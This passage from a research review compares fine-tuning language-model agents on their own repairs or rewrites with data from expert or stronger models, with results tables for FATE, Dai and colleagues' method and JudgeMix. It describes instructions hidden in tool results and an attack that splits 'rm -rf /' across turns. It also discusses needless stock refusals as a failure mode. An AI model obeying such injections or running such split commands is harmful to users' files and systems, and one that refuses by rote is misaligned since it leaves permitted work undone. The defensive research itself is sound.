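| Without familiarity | 20.7% | 39.4% | 74.6% |
| Without diversity | 20.2% | 40.9% | 75.3% |
| Validity alone | 20.1% | 39.2% | 78.3% |

Of the experiments that changed the data, this one comes closest to a controlled test of distance. Removing the familiarity bonus barely changed the pass rate, so the quality of the rewrites was probably similar. Without the bonus, scores fell by 3.8 points in other subjects and only 0.4 in mathematics. In a related comparison, standard errors across seeds were mostly between 0.3 and 0.5 points for single benchmarks, so the loss in other subjects is unlikely to be chance, but the loss in mathematics could be. Ordinary fine-tuning on the references left the model at 37.3% in other subjects, so the bonus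 accounts for about two thirds of the rewriter's gain over it in those subjects. Lower surprisal mostly protected existing abilities and did little to help the model learn the new one.

The results also conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues. All three models here learned less mathematics from their rewriting method, used without the weights, than from the reference solutions. One likely reason is that in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the reference solutions hardly helped the Qwen model and made the Llama model worse, so rewriting had more damage to prevent. The models and problem sets also differ.

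Training the rewriter for the 3-billion-parameter model took 38 GPU-hours, compared with about 6 for the fine-tuning. But a developer can reuse the rewriter, which was trained only on mathematics and also worked on medical exam questions. A model fine-tuned on its rewrites scored 63.9% on the medical test and 43.2% in other subjects, compared with 64.8% and 35.6% for one fine-tuned on the reference answers. Wang and colleagues did not test agents or safety.

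### Safety repairs by the agent or by a stronger model

Two studies of agent safety compared a model's own repairs with those of other models. Neither measured how far the repairs were from the agent's policy, although computing each repair's surprisal under that policy would have taken one forward pass.

In FATE, a method by Yin and colleagues, the agent writes eight repairs of each failed run. Verifiers score every repair for security, task completion, avoidance of needless refusals and valid tool use. FATE discards repairs that fall below a minimum on any of the last three scores. It also discards a repair if another is at least as good on all four scores and better on one. The agent trains on some of the remaining repairs, then trains further with reinforcement learning that uses the same scores. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on held-out tasks. The attacks are instructions hidden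 in tool results.

| Training | Attacks that succeed | Compliance with harmful requests | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 71.9% | 13.2% |
| Agent's failed runs, without repair | 83.4% | 75.0% | 10.8% |
| Agent's repairs, without the filter | 62.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Agent's repairs, selected for security alone | 55.2% | 14.1% | 28.6% |
| Agent's repairs with the filter, no reinforcement learning | 57.2% | 17.2% | 36.1% |
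| Stronger model's repairs | 56.8% | 17.2% | 34.4% |
| Full FATE | 54.0% | 12.5% | 39.2% |

In the full method, the agent's own repairs did slightly better than the stronger model's. Switching to the stronger model's repairs raised attack success by 2.8 points and harmful compliance by 4.7. Removing the filter had a much larger effect, raising attack success by 8.1 points and harmful compliance by 15.6.

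Even the small advantage of the agent's own repairs may have another cause. The description of the stronger-model variant doesn't make clear whether it included reinforcement learning. If it didn't, it should be compared with FATE without reinforcement learning, and the two have almost identical safety scores. The test is also small. All the compliance rates in the table are multiples of 1/64, which suggests about 64 harmful requests, so a gap of 4.7 points would be a difference of three requests.

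Dai and colleagues report a larger advantage for a model's own corrections. They study attackers who spread a harmful command over several turns. For example, an attacker first asks for a function that returns "rm -rf", then for one that returns "/", and finally asks the agent to run the two outputs as one command. To get a safe action, they show the same base model the harmful goal stated openly, collect eight responses, and pair one of them with the history of the attack.

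How much of the safe response enters the loss depends on what the model does with that history unaided:

- If it already stops safely, no tokens count.
- If it refuses in words but fails to issue the command that ends the task, only the tokens of that command count.
- Otherwise the full response counts, with four times the normal weight on its first 16 reasoning tokens and on the tokens that choose the action.

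A penalty on KL divergence keeps behavior on harmless tasks close to the original model's. The trained encoder summarizes the history in eight vectors for the frozen model.

Dai and colleagues took their training examples from 55 file-system tasks. On 295 tasks with other tools, attack success fell from 59.0% to 6.1% for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, and from 41.0% to zero for an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model. The safe behavior transferred to new tools, although the new tasks used the same ways of spreading a command over turns. On AgentDojo, which uses a different kind of attack, attack success fell less, from 20.7% to 13.1%. The Qwen3.5 model refused none of 50 harmless tasks.

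They then replaced the source of the safe responses and kept everything else the same. In the table, a safe stop means the model ended the task or refused when sampled from a saved history.

| Source of the safe responses | Successful attacks, out of 30 | Safe stops, training histories | Safe stops, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 9-billion-parameter model | 0 | 94% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 84% | 80% |
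| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4 | 84% | 67% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 11 | 66% | 56% |

Larger and more capable models supplied worse training data, and responses from the model in the same family came closest to the trained model's own. Responses from Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked equally well on the training histories, but their scores differed by 12.5 points on new tasks, as we would expect if unfamiliar corrections transfer poorly.

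However, the comparison favors the model's own responses. Dai and colleagues chose the loss weights and the number of vectors by testing on the same tasks, apparently with the model's own responses as training data. With other weights, up to 43% of attacks succeeded even with those responses, worse than the result for Kimi-K2.5. Each source of responses might need different settings. Freezing the model may also exaggerate the effect of distance, because eight vectors alone must make it produce text that it would rarely write, while ordinary fine-tuning can change the model itself.

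### Expert steps only where the agent goes wrong

On-policy expert corrections and DAgger let the expert act at random times, so that a weak agent's runs don't all fail early. Hsieh, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMix*, make the expert's turns depend on the agent's mistakes instead. At each step:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the expert model, acting as judge, accepts or rejects it.
2. The environment executes an accepted action. If the judge rejects the action, the expert's own action replaces it.
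3. In either case, the expert's action at that state becomes the training target. If the judge accepted the agent's proposal, the target has a reduced weight w in the loss.
4. After a rejection, JudgeMix also executes the agent's mistake on a side branch and records what the expert would do next. These examples teach recovery.

Hsieh and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps, and AutomationBench, which simulates office software. They collected eight runs per training task for every method. The figures are shares of test tasks completed.

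| Who acts during data collection | Whose actions the agent learns | AppWorld, 2B | AppWorld, 9B | AutomationBench, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.1% | 25.2% | 4.0% |
| Expert | Expert's | 32.1% | 77.4% | 17.8% |
| Agent | Agent's, from successful runs | – | 52.4% | 7.6% |
| Agent | Expert's | 17.2% | 77.8% | 13.4% |
| Agent first, then expert | Expert's | 34.8% | 77.9% | 14.0% |
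| Either, at random | Expert's | 35.6% | 77.0% | 21.0% |
| Agent, unless the judge rejects its action | Expert's | 40.9% | 78.7% | 28.5% |

The 9-billion-parameter model did about equally well on AppWorld no matter who acted during data collection, as long as it learned the expert's actions. The differences were larger on test tasks that require apps absent from training, where training on expert runs gave 65.0% and JudgeMix gave 69.8%. For the smaller model and on AutomationBench, data from the agent's states alone worked worse than expert runs. The smaller model had failed all 720 of its own AppWorld runs, so its data contained few states near the end of a successful task.

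JudgeMix's advantage comes mainly from its recovery examples, rather than from better timing of the expert's turns. Without these examples, the smaller model completed 33.4% of AppWorld tasks, compared with 35.6% when the expert's turns were placed at random. Adding them raised the completion rate by 7.5 points. The examples show the agent what to do after its own mistakes, so the gain supports the case for better coverage, though the larger training set may also have contributed.

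Varying the loss weights tests the effect of masking. With w = 1, the larger model completed 66.2% of AppWorld tasks with new apps, compared with 69.8% for the full method. Its best setting was w = 0, which leaves out every step that the agent already got right. The smaller model did best at w = 0.5. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that a weak model can reach a correct action through poor reasoning, so it can still learn from the expert's version. On AutomationBench, reducing the weight did not improve results.

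Hsieh and colleagues measured task success, not distance. Filtering runs by outcome made little difference. Without the filter, the smaller model's score rose from 40.9% to 42.6% and the larger model's fell from 78.7% to 77.5%. The filter in FATE probably mattered more because the agent wrote the repairs itself, and many were poor.

For safety edits, the judge would have to reject actions that are useful but unsafe, such as deleting the export folder to free space. When the harm is irreversible, recovery examples could only teach the agent to stop and report what it did.

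### When the data is too close

In the FATE experiments, training on the agent's own failed runs raised attack success from 81.2% to 83.4%. Successful runs are safer to imitate but limited to what the agent can already do. On AppWorld, training on them brought the 9-billion-parameter model to only 52.4%, about 25 points below the result for expert runs.

Wang and colleagues found a milder version of the same trade-off. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts preserved other abilities as well as the trained rewriter did, but it raised the 3-billion-parameter model's mathematics score by 0.9 points, compared with 2.2 for the rewriter. In another test, they removed the quarter of the examples that still had the reference solution because the rewriter had failed. Accuracy in other subjects rose from 43.2% to 43.7%, but mathematics fell from 21.1% to 20.3%. These unfamiliar solutions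 probably belonged to the hardest problems, which the model most needed to learn.

An agent that writes its own repairs must also be capable enough to write good ones. With FATE, attack success against the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell only from 88% to 72%, while against the 32-billion-parameter model it fell from 68% to 38%. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that weak agents may be unable to repair complex failures.

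Rewarding familiarity carries another risk when the outcome is safety, because stock refusals are short and predictable. If a rewriter could choose between "I can't help with that" and a careful check of the folder, the familiarity bonus would probably favor the refusal. FATE guards against this by setting minimum scores for task completion and needless refusals. When Yin and colleagues selected repairs for security alone, attack success stayed close to full FATE's, but task completion under attack fell from 39.2% to 28.6%.

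The developer therefore has to check that rewriting has kept the correction. A single decision barely changes mean surprisal, so the developer needs to score the deciding token separately and have a judge read the step. If that token's surprisal has fallen from 3.9 nats to almost zero, the rewriter has probably replaced the correction with something the agent was already doing.
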